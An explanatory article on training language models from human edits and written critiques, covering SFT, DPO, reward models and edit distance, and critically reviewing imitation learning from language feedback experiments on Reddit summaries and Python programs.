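# Training language models on human edits and written critiques of their outputs

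## How corrections to a model's answers become training data

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Users and paid reviewers often correct what it writes, either by rewriting the faulty passage or by describing what is wrong and letting the model fix it. Developers can train the model on both kinds of correction so that it later writes better answers without help. This training is part of post-training, the stages that turn a general text predictor into a useful assistant.

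Researchers trained systems on human corrections and comments before large language models existed. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, traces the practice back through machine translation, where people corrected machine output by hand. Simard and colleagues (2007) used such corrections to train a system that repaired translations automatically, and Denkowski and colleagues (2014) used them to improve the translation system itself. Dialogue researchers used conversational comments instead of corrections. Li and colleagues (2017) trained a question-answering system to predict what people would say about its answers, and Hancock and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot that asked for a comment whenever it estimated that its partner was dissatisfied.

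### Answers as probabilities

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. It does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The model produces an answer by drawing tokens one at a time from these probabilities. Its first answer, called the draft, is therefore one of many it could have produced, and training changes the probabilities of all of them.

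Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest way to change those odds. The developer supplies a target answer for each prompt and adjusts the parameters to minimise the negative log-probability of the target:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that this is the same loss developers use when they first train a model on raw text. The data differ, and the loss leaves out the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

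Suppose the target has "3" at some position, where the model gives "2" a probability of 0.6 and "3" only 0.3. The "3" adds $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$ to the loss. If training raises its probability to 0.9, it adds only about 0.11. Since the probabilities at each position sum to one, "2" can then have at most 0.1. Fine-tuning on right answers thus makes wrong ones less likely without including them in the training data.

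### Four ways to correct one sentence

In an invented example, a user writes, "Tell the staff, as briefly as you can, that Friday's meeting moves from 2 pm to 3 pm," and the model drafts, "Please note that Friday's meeting has moved to 2 pm." The hour is wrong, and "Please note that" is padding. A person could respond to this draft in several ways.

| Kind of input | What the person supplies |
|---|---|
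| Answer written from scratch | "Friday's meeting: now 3 pm." |
| Choice between two drafts | Prefers the draft above to "Quick update, team: the meeting on Friday is now at 2 pm!" |
| Edited answer | "Friday's meeting has moved to 3 pm." |
| Critique | "The new time is 3 pm, not 2 pm. And drop 'Please note that'; I asked for brief." |

An answer written from scratch gives the model a complete target that doesn't depend on the model's draft. It also takes the most work, because the writer has to know the answer and compose all of it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such demonstrations as costly and difficult to scale.

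Choosing between two texts takes the least effort, but it yields at most one bit of information. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer in such data is often only better than the alternative, not correct. In the example, both drafts name the wrong hour. A model can still learn from the choice, perhaps that plain notices are better than chirpy ones, but not that the hour is wrong.

An edited answer provides both a target to train on and a comparison with the original draft. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this for agents acting in simulated environments. It defines a correction as a change $\Delta$ to a particular attempt $\xi$, such that $\xi + \Delta$ ranks above $\xi$. A demonstration, by contrast, does not depend on any particular attempt by the agent. Because a correction includes a preference by definition, nobody has to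 ask for one separately. The editor must read the draft, find the faults and fix them, which is quick when the draft is nearly right. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is now the usual situation, since good models tend to produce something reasonable that needs only small changes. The draft also influences what the editor writes, an effect called anchoring. For example, "has moved to" survives in the edited notice because the editor had no reason to change it, but the same person might have written something else when starting from nothing.

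An edit does not include a reason. Anyone comparing the two notices can see that the editor cut three words, but has to guess whether the editor wanted brevity or simply dislikes that phrase. The critique states the reason. It can also come from someone who sees a fault but could not fix it, such as a person who cannot program but sees a program print the wrong total. However, a critique does not contain a finished answer, so a person or a model still has to write one.

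According to *Bridging the Gap*, feedback in simpler formats is generally easier to collect and train on but carries less information. The formats can be combined. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had the same annotator choose between two summaries of a post, criticise a third and write an ideal one.

### From the correction to a training example

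The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the edited answer. The developer discards the model's draft and trains on the prompt and the edited text as if the person had written all of it. Misra and colleagues point out that users may improve a draft only partway. For example, a hurried editor might correct the hour and leave the rest, giving "Please note that Friday's meeting has moved to 3 pm." SFT would then train the model to produce the whole sentence, including the unnecessary "Please note that."

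The second route keeps the draft and pairs it with the edited answer to form a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. The label is correct as long as the edit improved the draft, which even a partial edit usually does. Preference pairs usually consist of two samples from a model, but here a person produced one answer by editing the other.

Developers can use preference pairs to train a reward model, a model that scores answers as people would. It is typically a language model refitted to output a single number $r(x, y)$. The standard recipe assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

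$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and an answer with a much higher score than the other has a probability near one. Training adjusts the scores until the preferences people expressed become likely. The finished reward model can then score answers that no person has read. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

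Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same pairs without building a separate reward model. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-probability that an answer has gained since training began. With $g_c$ for the gain of the better answer and $g_r$ for that of the worse one, DPO minimises

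$$-\log \sigma(\beta g_c - \beta g_r)$$

The better answer should gain more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the worse one. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. At the start, neither answer's probability has changed, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the edited notice by 2 and lowers that of the draft by 1, the bracketed term becomes 0.3 and the loss falls to about 0.554.

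But the bracket also equals 0.3 if the edited notice loses 1 and the draft loses 4. DPO rewards only the gap between them, which Lambert describes as one of its core problems, because both answers can become less likely while the probability shifts to texts that appear nowhere in the data. Fine-tuning on the edited answer avoids this problem because it trains the model to make that answer more likely.

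When a hurried editor corrects the hour but leaves the padding before it, training on the draft and edit as a pair works better than training on the edit alone. The two texts are identical up to the hour, so the shared tokens have the same probabilities in both terms of the DPO formula and cancel. All of the training signal comes from the hour onward. DPO therefore gives the padding no direct push in either direction, whereas SFT would have reinforced it.

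A third route measures how much the person had to change. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Counting in words, the full edit of the notice takes four steps:

1. delete "Please"
2. delete "note"
3. delete "that"
4. replace "2" with "3"

No shorter sequence of edits works, because the edited notice is three words shorter than the draft and contains one word the draft lacks. Counted in characters, the distance is 18. Misra and colleagues count in tokens, following *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), a study of writing assistants. They treat the distance as a penalty and train one model to predict it for any draft. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write drafts that people would leave unedited.

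Edit distance can use an untouched draft as training data. The distance is zero, which clearly signals approval, whereas a preference pair made of two identical texts teaches DPO nothing. However, edit distance measures how much text changed, not how serious the fault was. Removing padding can count as three steps and correcting a wrong hour as only one, even though the wrong hour is the more serious fault because it makes staff turn up an hour early.

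A critique must be turned into a revised answer before it can be used in these routes. The developer gives a refinement model the prompt, the draft and the critique, and asks for a new version, called the refinement. The training example pairs the original prompt with the refinement and leaves out the draft and critique, so the model learns to give the better answer from the prompt alone. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), the method of Scheurer and colleagues, does this with several refinements and selects among them. This depends on the refinement model understanding the critique. If it corrects the hour but misses the complaint about padding, the model will be trained on a padded answer.

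For a one-sentence notice, SFT needs only a better text. For longer work, it can also need a record of the steps that lead to the improved result. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains why for models that build websites over many steps. An automated programmer revises a finished site in response to a critique, but the record of its revisions starts from existing code, while the model in training has to start from a written request. Li and colleagues therefore replay the record of how the original site was built, find the step that last wrote each faulty line, and change that step so that the replay ends in the revised site.

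### Correcting once and correcting for good

A critique can also improve an answer without any training. In an example from the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a model lists some major environmental concerns, and a comment asks for specific examples and the regions most affected. A second prompt containing the question, the list and the comment then produces a fuller answer that mentions the Amazon and coral bleaching. The model wrote the comment itself in this example, but a person's critique would go in the same place in the prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so the improvement is lost when the comment is no longer in the prompt.

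People who can't retrain a model can still correct it at use. A system can store old comments and insert them into later prompts when a similar request arrives. But someone has to write the comments first, and the system has to find the right one when it is needed.

Training aims to make the critique unnecessary. Song and colleagues define the goal as a higher expected quality for the model's first answer to a prompt without a critique, which they distinguish from the total quality of the whole exchange of answer, critique and revision. A model can raise that total by getting better at following critiques, without improving its first answers. They therefore use the revised answer, which the model wrote after seeing the critique, to update its response to the original prompt alone. They say this "compiles away" the need for feedback.

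Training a model in this way on its own better-informed answers is called self-distillation. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, describe it as one model in two roles. The student is given only the question, while the self-teacher is also given the feedback. Training pulls the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's. In the notice, the self-teacher is given "3 pm, not 2 pm" and might assign "3" a probability of 0.95 where the student assigns it 0.3, so training changes the student a lot at that token. At "meeting" the two presumably agree already, so little changes. However, the student has no independent check on the feedback. If the person had mistyped the critique as "4 pm", a self-teacher that followed it would favour "4", and training would pull the student towards "4" just as strongly.

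## Summaries revised from written critiques

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) began with a small experiment on Reddit posts. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) themselves wrote 100 critiques of machine-made summaries and used them to fine-tune the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A year later the same group named the method and repeated the work with 5,000 critiques from paid annotators. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) then combined the summary experiments with a similar study of computer programs and revised the mathematics. The models are long out of date, but the experiments compared critiques, human-written answers and preference choices on the same posts.

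One post from the 2022 paper shows that the method relies on the critique. A woman suspects that her boyfriend visited an old flame, and the draft summary covered only whether she should ask her "committed boyfriend" if he had lied. The critique was to drop "committed", which the post doesn't emphasise, and to add several missing facts: the visit would have come about four months into the relationship, he had already denied it when they were both drunk, and he had lied to her before. The chosen refinement made nearly all of these changes. When the researchers had the model improve the same draft without the critique, it kept "committed" and added only that she was torn.

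### From a critique to a fine-tuned model

In the 2023 version, a round of ILF has five steps:

1. A model drafts a summary of a post. Scheurer and colleagues used FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.
2. A person reads the post and the draft, and writes a critique of the draft's most important shortcoming.
3. FeedME receives the post, the draft and the critique, and writes five refinements.
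4. FeedME scores each refinement on whether it incorporates the critique, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to produce the chosen refinement from the post alone.

The fine-tuned model can then write new drafts for people to criticise. In principle a single model could do all the writing and learning. But OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune FeedME, so a different model learned from the critiques of FeedME's drafts.

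The score in step 4 comes from a plain question. The researchers show FeedME the post, the draft, the critique and a refinement, ask whether the new summary incorporates the feedback, and read off the probability that its next word is "Yes":

$$R = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the refinement scores 0.75. Language models are sensitive to the exact wording of such questions, so the researchers wrote five versions and averaged the scores.

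They tested this selection on 200 posts by having people rank the refinements. FeedME's choice beat a randomly chosen refinement 56.0% of the time (± 3 points), but choosing the longest refinement did better, at 65.0%. A journal reviewer noticed this. Chen and colleagues replied in their *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses* that human raters often favour longer text even when its content is no better, and that they did not want the method to depend on that bias. This is a fair reason not to select by length, but human raters also judged the final results, so the same bias could have affected those.

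The extra length may also have made the refinements better summaries, by leaving room for information the drafts had missed. The drafts averaged 29 tokens, while the annotators' own summaries averaged 41, and 77% of the critiques concerned coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary contained.

### The objective behind the fine-tuning

The last step of ILF is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues derive it from a more general aim, which is to make the model's answers follow a distribution that favours good ones. For a post $x$ and a summary $y$ with score $R(x, y)$, they define the target as

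$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(x, y)\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the target favours high scores. If two summaries score 0.9 and 0.6, the target makes the higher-scoring one about 1.35 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 20 times as likely when $\beta = 10$.

Training should bring the model $\pi_\theta$ close to this target. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

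$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The target does not change during training, so only the $\pi_\theta$ in the denominator matters. Minimising the divergence therefore means minimising

$$-\sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the supervised fine-tuning loss, averaged over answers drawn from the target distribution. Nobody can sample from this distribution, because that would require scoring every possible summary.

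Importance sampling gets round this by drawing from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, and correcting for the difference. Each sample receives a weight equal to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal:

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In ILF the proposal is the whole procedure of drafting, criticising and refining. Writing $y_0$ for the draft, $f$ for the critique and $\rho$ for the refinement model, its probability of ending in summary $y$ is

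$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\, f} \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y_0)\; \rho(y \mid x, y_0, f)$$

The critique makes $q$ a better source of summaries than the untrained model, because the refinements should already be fairly good. But calculating the weights requires the value of $q$, which nobody can compute because it is a sum over every draft the model might have written and every critique a person might have made of it.

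Chen and colleagues therefore assume that $q$ is roughly the same for all the refinements they sample. It then cancels when they rescale the weights to add up to one, and refinement $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta R_j)}$$

If five refinements have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, then with $\beta = 10$ the best one receives about 64% of the weight and the second-best 23%. With $\beta = 100$ the best receives more than 99.99%. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, all the weight goes to the best refinement $y^*$, and the loss for the post becomes $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, which is the loss ILF minimises in its last step.

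The assumption about $q$ is hard to defend as it stands. One reviewer objected that the method never divides by the proposal's probability and could not do so. Chen and colleagues replied in the review responses that human feedback is consistently good, so they assume all the refinements are of equal quality. But equally good summaries need not be equally probable. If a model gave every token a probability of one half, a 20-token summary would be about a million times as likely as an equally good 40-token one. Selecting among the refinements also helped, which it would not have done if they were all equally good.

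The assumption matters little once $\beta$ is very large, because the factor $\exp(\beta R)$ then outweighs any fixed difference in $q$ and the refinement with the highest score is chosen. So the large-$\beta$ limit justifies the training step. Even then, the chosen refinement is only the best of five samples, and a much better summary may never have been sampled.

The limit is also hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' claim, in the same paper, that ILF teaches a model to produce a diverse set of good answers, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for whatever behaviour earns the highest reward. ILF might do this with moderate $\beta$ and several weighted refinements per post. With unlimited $\beta$, the target puts all its probability on the top-scoring summary, and the training data contain one answer per post. Any variety in the trained model's summaries of a single post has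 to come from what GPT-3 could already write or from what it learned across different posts.

In their 2023 paper, Scheurer and colleagues had reached the same training step through Bayesian inference. They alternated between using critiques to obtain better answers than the current model gives and training the model to produce those answers. They argued informally that a reasonable draft and an informative critique should lead to an improved version, a claim that needs to be tested by experiment.

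### Did the critiques improve the drafts?

Scheurer and colleagues first checked whether models could follow a correction. They built sentences from a list of 25 offensive words, always including the phrase "nice person", and told the model to remove one, two or three particular insults and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. They used 50 sentences for each number of insults from one to ten. Every sentence had a single right answer, so the test needed no human judges.

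Only models with 175 billion parameters managed the task with any regularity, and the best succeeded 38.5% of the time. The researchers' conclusion that large models incorporate feedback accurately is generous given that rate. They used the largest models for summaries because of this result. The size threshold applies to the models of 2022, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for later ones.

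For summaries, the researchers had to separate the effect of the critique from the effect of asking for a rewrite alone. People ranked several versions of each summary, and the researchers counted how often each version beat the original draft. Other crowdworkers judged whether each version addressed the critique's main point.

| Version of the summary | Beat the draft | Addressed the main criticism |
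|---|---|---|
| Rewritten without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refined with a critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refined with a critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by a person from scratch | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The selected refinements beat the draft 69.1% of the time, 19.1 points above the 50% expected of a version no better than the draft. Rewriting without a critique accounts for 9.4 of those points, adding the critique for 4.5, and selection for 5.2. Some of the selection's 5.2 points are also due to the critique, because selection favors refinements that incorporate it.

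The critique had a much larger effect on whether the refinement fixed the main fault, raising the share that did from 30.8% to 49.6%. Overall preference rose only slightly, which suggests that some refinements fixed the fault but made something else worse, or that the fault mattered less to the judges than to the critic. Even with selection, more than two in five refinements missed the main criticism. ILF trains on those too, because it keeps the best of the five even when none is good.

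The annotator who wrote each human summary had also criticised the draft, so many of the writers had probably just written the critique themselves. The 74.0% for people is therefore weak evidence that a competent writer avoids the fault without being told, although Scheurer and colleagues note that these writers did not receive the critique.

In the 2022 experiment, whether a critique helped depended on how good the draft already was. Judges ranked five summaries of each post, including the draft. When the draft came fourth, refinements written with a critique beat it 83.0% of the time, compared with 49.0% for rewrites without one. When the draft came second, refinements with a critique beat it 7.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for rewrites without one. Both figures are low partly because few summaries can outrank a draft in second place, but that doesn't explain why refinements with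 a critique did worse than rewrites without one. A model told to change a good summary may spoil it. ILF for summaries nevertheless collects a critique for every draft, on the assumption that each needs improving.

### What the trained model learned

The main experiment used 5,000 training posts and 698 test posts. Scheurer and colleagues hired 31 annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI, and collection and evaluation together cost about $40,000. Human judges compared each method's summaries with the annotators' own. The win rate is the share of posts on which the method's summary ranked higher, with ties counting as half. A second evaluation added the combined methods and ranked a different set of summaries together.

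| Method, trained on 5,000 examples | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME without further training | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's drafts | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to write a critique, then a refinement | – | 26.1% |
| FeedME, best of 64 by reward model | above 31.3% | 45.1% |
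| ILF, best of 64 by reward model | – | 50.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of just under two points. ILF came first among the fine-tuning methods, and the researchers were surprised that it beat training on human summaries, which judges generally preferred to the refinements. But its lead was only 2.4 points in the first evaluation and 0.6 in the second, and chance could produce either difference. The data suggest that refinements were about as good to train on as human summaries, which is notable because nobody had to write the refinements. One possible reason is that refinements are closer to what the model would write anyway, an idea that the work on programs examined in more detail.

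GPT-3 trained on FeedME's unimproved drafts scored 4.8 points above FeedME, so more than half of ILF's 8.8-point advantage over FeedME appeared without any critique. A reviewer asked why the study had not also tested GPT-3 before fine-tuning, which would have shown how much training of any kind contributed. Chen and colleagues said in the review responses that human evaluation was too expensive to include both models and that FeedME was the stronger of the two.

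The researchers also trained GPT-3 to take a post and a draft and write the critique before the refinement, hoping that identifying the fault would help it write a better version. The win rate was 26.1%, ten points below standard ILF. They attributed this to the added difficulty of producing both texts, and thought a larger dataset or better settings might help. Standard ILF discards the wording of the critique once it has a refinement, whereas later methods such as *Text2Grad* match phrases in a critique to the words they concern and use those matches directly in training.

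### Critiques compared with preference choices

The researchers trained a reward model on the annotators' choices between two summaries of each post. They started from OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it to answer whether a summary was excellent, with "Yes" as the label for the preferred summary and "No" for the other. On new pairs, its choice matched the annotators' choice 73.4% of the time. At test time, FeedME wrote 64 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked one.

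This best-of-64 method beat every form of fine-tuning at every dataset size. Applied to the ILF model's summaries instead of FeedME's, it reached 50.8%, level with the human summaries. The gain over ILF alone should be measured against ILF's 36.0% in the second evaluation, not its 31.3% in the first, so the reward model added 14.8 points. Using the ILF model instead of FeedME to generate the 64 summaries added 5.7 points. Scheurer and colleagues infer that critiques and choices provide different information about what people want. The figures are consistent with this, but most of the improvement to human level came from the choices and the extra computation.

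The experiment's comparison of the two kinds of feedback is uneven in both directions. Best-of-64 writes and scores 64 summaries for every one that it delivers, while the ILF model writes one. A fairer comparison would also have used the reward model to train the language model, for instance by reinforcement learning, which the researchers avoided as more complicated. On the other hand, annotators in a timed sample took about 183 seconds to write a critique and only about 62 to choose between two summaries. At those rates, 5,000 critiques take about 253 hours and 5,000 choices about 85, so the preference data gave the better result with about a third of the labour.

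ILF also needs a person to critique every new draft, unless a model writes the critiques instead, whereas a trained reward model needs no further labels.

One journal reviewer had expected ILF to need less data than reinforcement learning from human preferences. Chen and colleagues replied that early reward models for summaries had used tens of thousands of comparisons, while ILF used about 5,000 critiques. They accepted that the counts are hard to compare, because a comparison may be cheaper to collect than a critique. But they suspected that critiques would still cost less in total, since a comparison cannot specify what to change or where. Nobody in this line of work measured how many comparisons one critique is worth, and the best-of-64 result gives little support to their guess.

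### Why 100 critiques stopped being enough

The 2022 experiment had produced better results. GPT-3 trained on refinements from only 100 critiques wrote summaries that beat those of Reddit users 51.0% of the time, and it also outperformed FeedME. In 2023, training on 100 refinements gave a win rate of 19.6%, the same as training on 100 drafts and below FeedME's 22.5%.

Part of the drop comes from a harder comparison. In 2022 the human summaries were the ones Reddit users had attached to their own posts, often in a hurry and with the rest of the post in view. In 2023 trained annotators wrote new ones, which judges preferred to the Reddit versions about 72% of the time. Better human summaries lower every method's win rate, but they don't explain why ILF fell below FeedME, since both were compared with the same summaries.

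The difference between the critiques is a better explanation. In 2022 two of the researchers wrote them, under instructions to say how the summary should improve. Their critique of the draft about the old flame lists most of what a good summary of that post would contain, so turning its points into two sentences would produce one. In 2023 the annotators freely described the single most important shortcoming, in about 20 tokens on average. A hundred of the researchers' critiques therefore contained far more of the content of the finished summaries than a hundred of the annotators' did.

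The selection step gives some independent evidence for this. The 2022 version generated 20 refinements and kept the one whose text embedding was closest to the critique's. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. This method works if the critique describes the desired summary. On the annotators' critiques, it picked a better-than-random refinement only 48.3% of the time, no better than chance, so the researchers prompted FeedME to choose instead.

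The two studies also differed in their prompts, training settings and evaluation. In 2022 the researchers judged the summaries themselves, on 100 test samples, while the later study used independent judges and 698 samples. Scheurer and colleagues consider the critiques the most likely cause of the different results, but they did not test both kinds of critique on the same posts with everything else held fixed. Until someone does, the 2022 result is best read as showing what 100 expert critiques can do when the experts have the answer in mind and also grade the outcome.

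### How far the training moved the model

To explain why refinements worked as well as human summaries, Scheurer and colleagues measured how predictable each kind of text was for GPT-3 before fine-tuning. Its average loss was 1.19 on the drafts, 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries (lower is more predictable). After fine-tuning, the model trained on refinements still predicted new refinements better than the model trained on human summaries predicted new human summaries. This suggests that GPT-3 could imitate refinements more closely. It does not show that refinements were better summaries, since the drafts were the most predictable and judges liked them least.

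The researchers found that fine-tuning on refinements changed GPT-3 more, as measured by the KL divergence between the model before and after fine-tuning. A smaller change would be expected if the refinements were already close to what GPT-3 would write.

| Training data | Divergence on the trained model's text | Divergence on the original model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Refinements (ILF) | 1.10 | 0.60 |
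| Human summaries | 0.55 | 0.12 |

ILF moved the model furthest from its starting point, measured in either direction. (The 2023 paper's discussion puts human summaries second, but its figures put them last.) Scheurer and colleagues called the result surprising and suggested that the larger change might partly explain ILF's larger gains. They also had reason for concern, because earlier research on reward models had found that models that drift further from their starting point are more likely to pick up undesirable behaviour. They did not test whether that applies to ILF.

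The researchers measured divergence on 64-token texts that each model wrote from a blank start, with no Reddit post to summarise. The divergence therefore shows how much the model's writing changed in general, and may be a poor measure of how much its summaries changed. A difference in style, which the researchers did not discuss, might explain the result. FeedME wrote both the drafts and the refinements, presumably in a fairly uniform style, while up to 31 annotators wrote the human summaries. Thousands of examples in one style could push GPT-3 in a single direction, even if each example is easy to predict, while examples in many styles might partly cancel out. The drafts also moved the model further than the human summaries did, which fits this explanation.

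### Repeating the procedure

ILF is meant to run in rounds, with people criticising the improved model's new drafts. Scheurer and colleagues tried this with only 100 critiques per round. They trained a model on 100 refinements, then trained two copies of it further. One copy learned from 100 more refinements of FeedME's drafts, and the other from refinements of its own new drafts. The second copy's summaries won 53.2% of the time, a lead of less than two standard errors.

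The multi-round models lost their lead in a tougher comparison, against models trained in one go on first-round refinements. A model trained on 200 of these refinements did as well as the two-round model, and one trained on 300 did as well as the three-round model. The refinements from later rounds may still have been better, because a fresh copy of GPT-3 trained on the pooled refinements from all three rounds beat the model trained on 300 first-round refinements 55.6% of the time.

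Chen and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained in successive stages forgets what it learned in earlier ones, whereas a fresh model learns everything together. That would explain the three-round results, but not why a fresh model trained on two pooled rounds won only 48.9% of its comparisons. One reviewer said the claim that repeated rounds continuously improve a model was overstated. In the review responses, they agreed that these experiments were limited and needed more thorough analysis.

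## Programs repaired from written critiques

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applies ILF to short Python programs, which a computer can check by running them. Summaries need a reader to judge them, so the experiments on Reddit posts relied on a language model to choose refinements and on people to rank the results. The code experiment trained CodeGen-Mono, a 2022 model with 6.1 billion parameters, and the 2024 journal paper repeats the experiment with some additions.

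One task is to sum the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The draft sorts the list and adds the first three entries. It gets the task's example right (10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 7, with the answer 37) because every number is positive. Given 10, −5, 3, 8 and 1, it would add −5, 1 and 3 and return −1 instead of 12. According to the critique, the code sums the smallest numbers rather than the smallest positive ones, and "needs to disregard negatives and 0." The repair adds one line before the sorting, `lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]`, which keeps only the positive numbers.

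### Tests in place of a judge

The tasks come from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 974 exercises for beginners. Each has a description, a reference solution and three unit tests, which check that the program returns the right output for a given input. Chen and colleagues copied one of the tests into the description to show the expected input and output format.

A refinement's score is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, rather than a model's estimate as it was for summaries. Only drafts that fail a test need a critique, whereas every summary received one.

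This filter is more reliable than a model's opinion, but it doesn't check whether a refinement used the critique, so one that ignored the critique and solved the task another way would pass. Three tests can also miss a fault, just as the example with seven positive numbers misses the one in the draft. All passing programs score the same, so the researchers picked one at random for each task, and nothing in the procedure favours clear or efficient code.

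### From 974 tasks to 78 examples

The training data took shape in six steps:

1. CodeGen wrote 30 programs for each task. On about 321 tasks, none of the 30 passed.
2. Annotators looked at up to ten failing programs per task and chose one that seemed easy to fix. They wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to put it right, without giving whole lines of code. Then they repaired the program themselves with as few changes as possible.
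3. The researchers kept an annotation if the repair passed the tests, the critique was correct and the edit distance was less than half the length of the longer program. This left 195.
4. Annotations for 44 tasks trained the refinement model, a copy of CodeGen that learned to produce the human repair from the faulty program and the critique.
5. The refinement model wrote 30 refinements for each of another 128 tasks, using the human critiques. At least one refinement passed on 61% of them.
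6. One passing refinement from each of these tasks went into the final training set of 78 examples. A fresh copy of CodeGen learned to write these programs from the task description alone.

The procedure drops the most difficult cases at two points. By the third step, it had removed more than a third of the 321 tasks, some because every draft would have needed extensive correction. It removed another 50 because the refinement model never produced a passing program. The remaining programs mostly need only a small change, so the experiment provides little evidence about programs that need a new approach.

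### Whether the repairs depended on the critiques

Chen and colleagues measured success with a statistic called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. If a model writes $n$ programs for a task and $c$ of them pass, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The part after the minus sign is the chance that $k$ programs drawn from the $n$ all fail. If 3 programs out of 30 pass, the first-try rate is 10%, but the rate for ten tries is about 72%.

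Before a refinement model was trained, CodeGen was tested to see whether it could use a critique at all. The prompt contained one worked example of a repair, followed by a faulty program and its critique. CodeGen succeeded on the first try on 2.0% of tasks and within ten tries on 13.8%. When the critiques were shuffled so that each program came with a comment about a different program, those rates fell to 0.4% and 4.0%.

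A journal reviewer objected that an unrelated critique might do harm by distracting the model, and suggested comparing against a bare instruction such as "Fix the code". Chen and colleagues replied that a prompt without a critique is shorter and so gives the model fewer tokens over which to compute, which would confound the comparison in another way. They still wanted to run it, but spent their limited time on other experiments. The missing comparison matters because in the summary experiments, rewriting without a critique produced about half of the improvement over the draft. The effect is probably smaller for programs, because CodeGen had already failed 30 times on each of these tasks when working from the description, so a bare request to try again would be unlikely to solve many of them.

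Training on the 44 human repairs raised the refinement model's success to 19% on the first try and 47% within ten. The researchers did not repeat the shuffling test on the trained model, so some of its improvement may come from learning to recognize CodeGen's typical mistakes rather than from using the critiques.

The refinement model also did worse when a critique named more bugs. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting such critiques and applying one point at a time, since earlier work had found that CodeGen follows instructions better over several turns. That may help, but a program with four bugs is harder to repair than a program with one, however well the critic describes them. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from longer critiques and how much from programs with more bugs.

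### What a three-point lead is worth

The final test used 100 tasks held out from training, including ones CodeGen could already solve. The last two columns give the share of tasks solved on the first try and within ten tries.

| Training data | First try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements by the trained refinement model (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
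| Refinements by GPT-3.5 from human critiques | 34% | 68% |
| Refinements by GPT-4 from human critiques | 32% | 65% |

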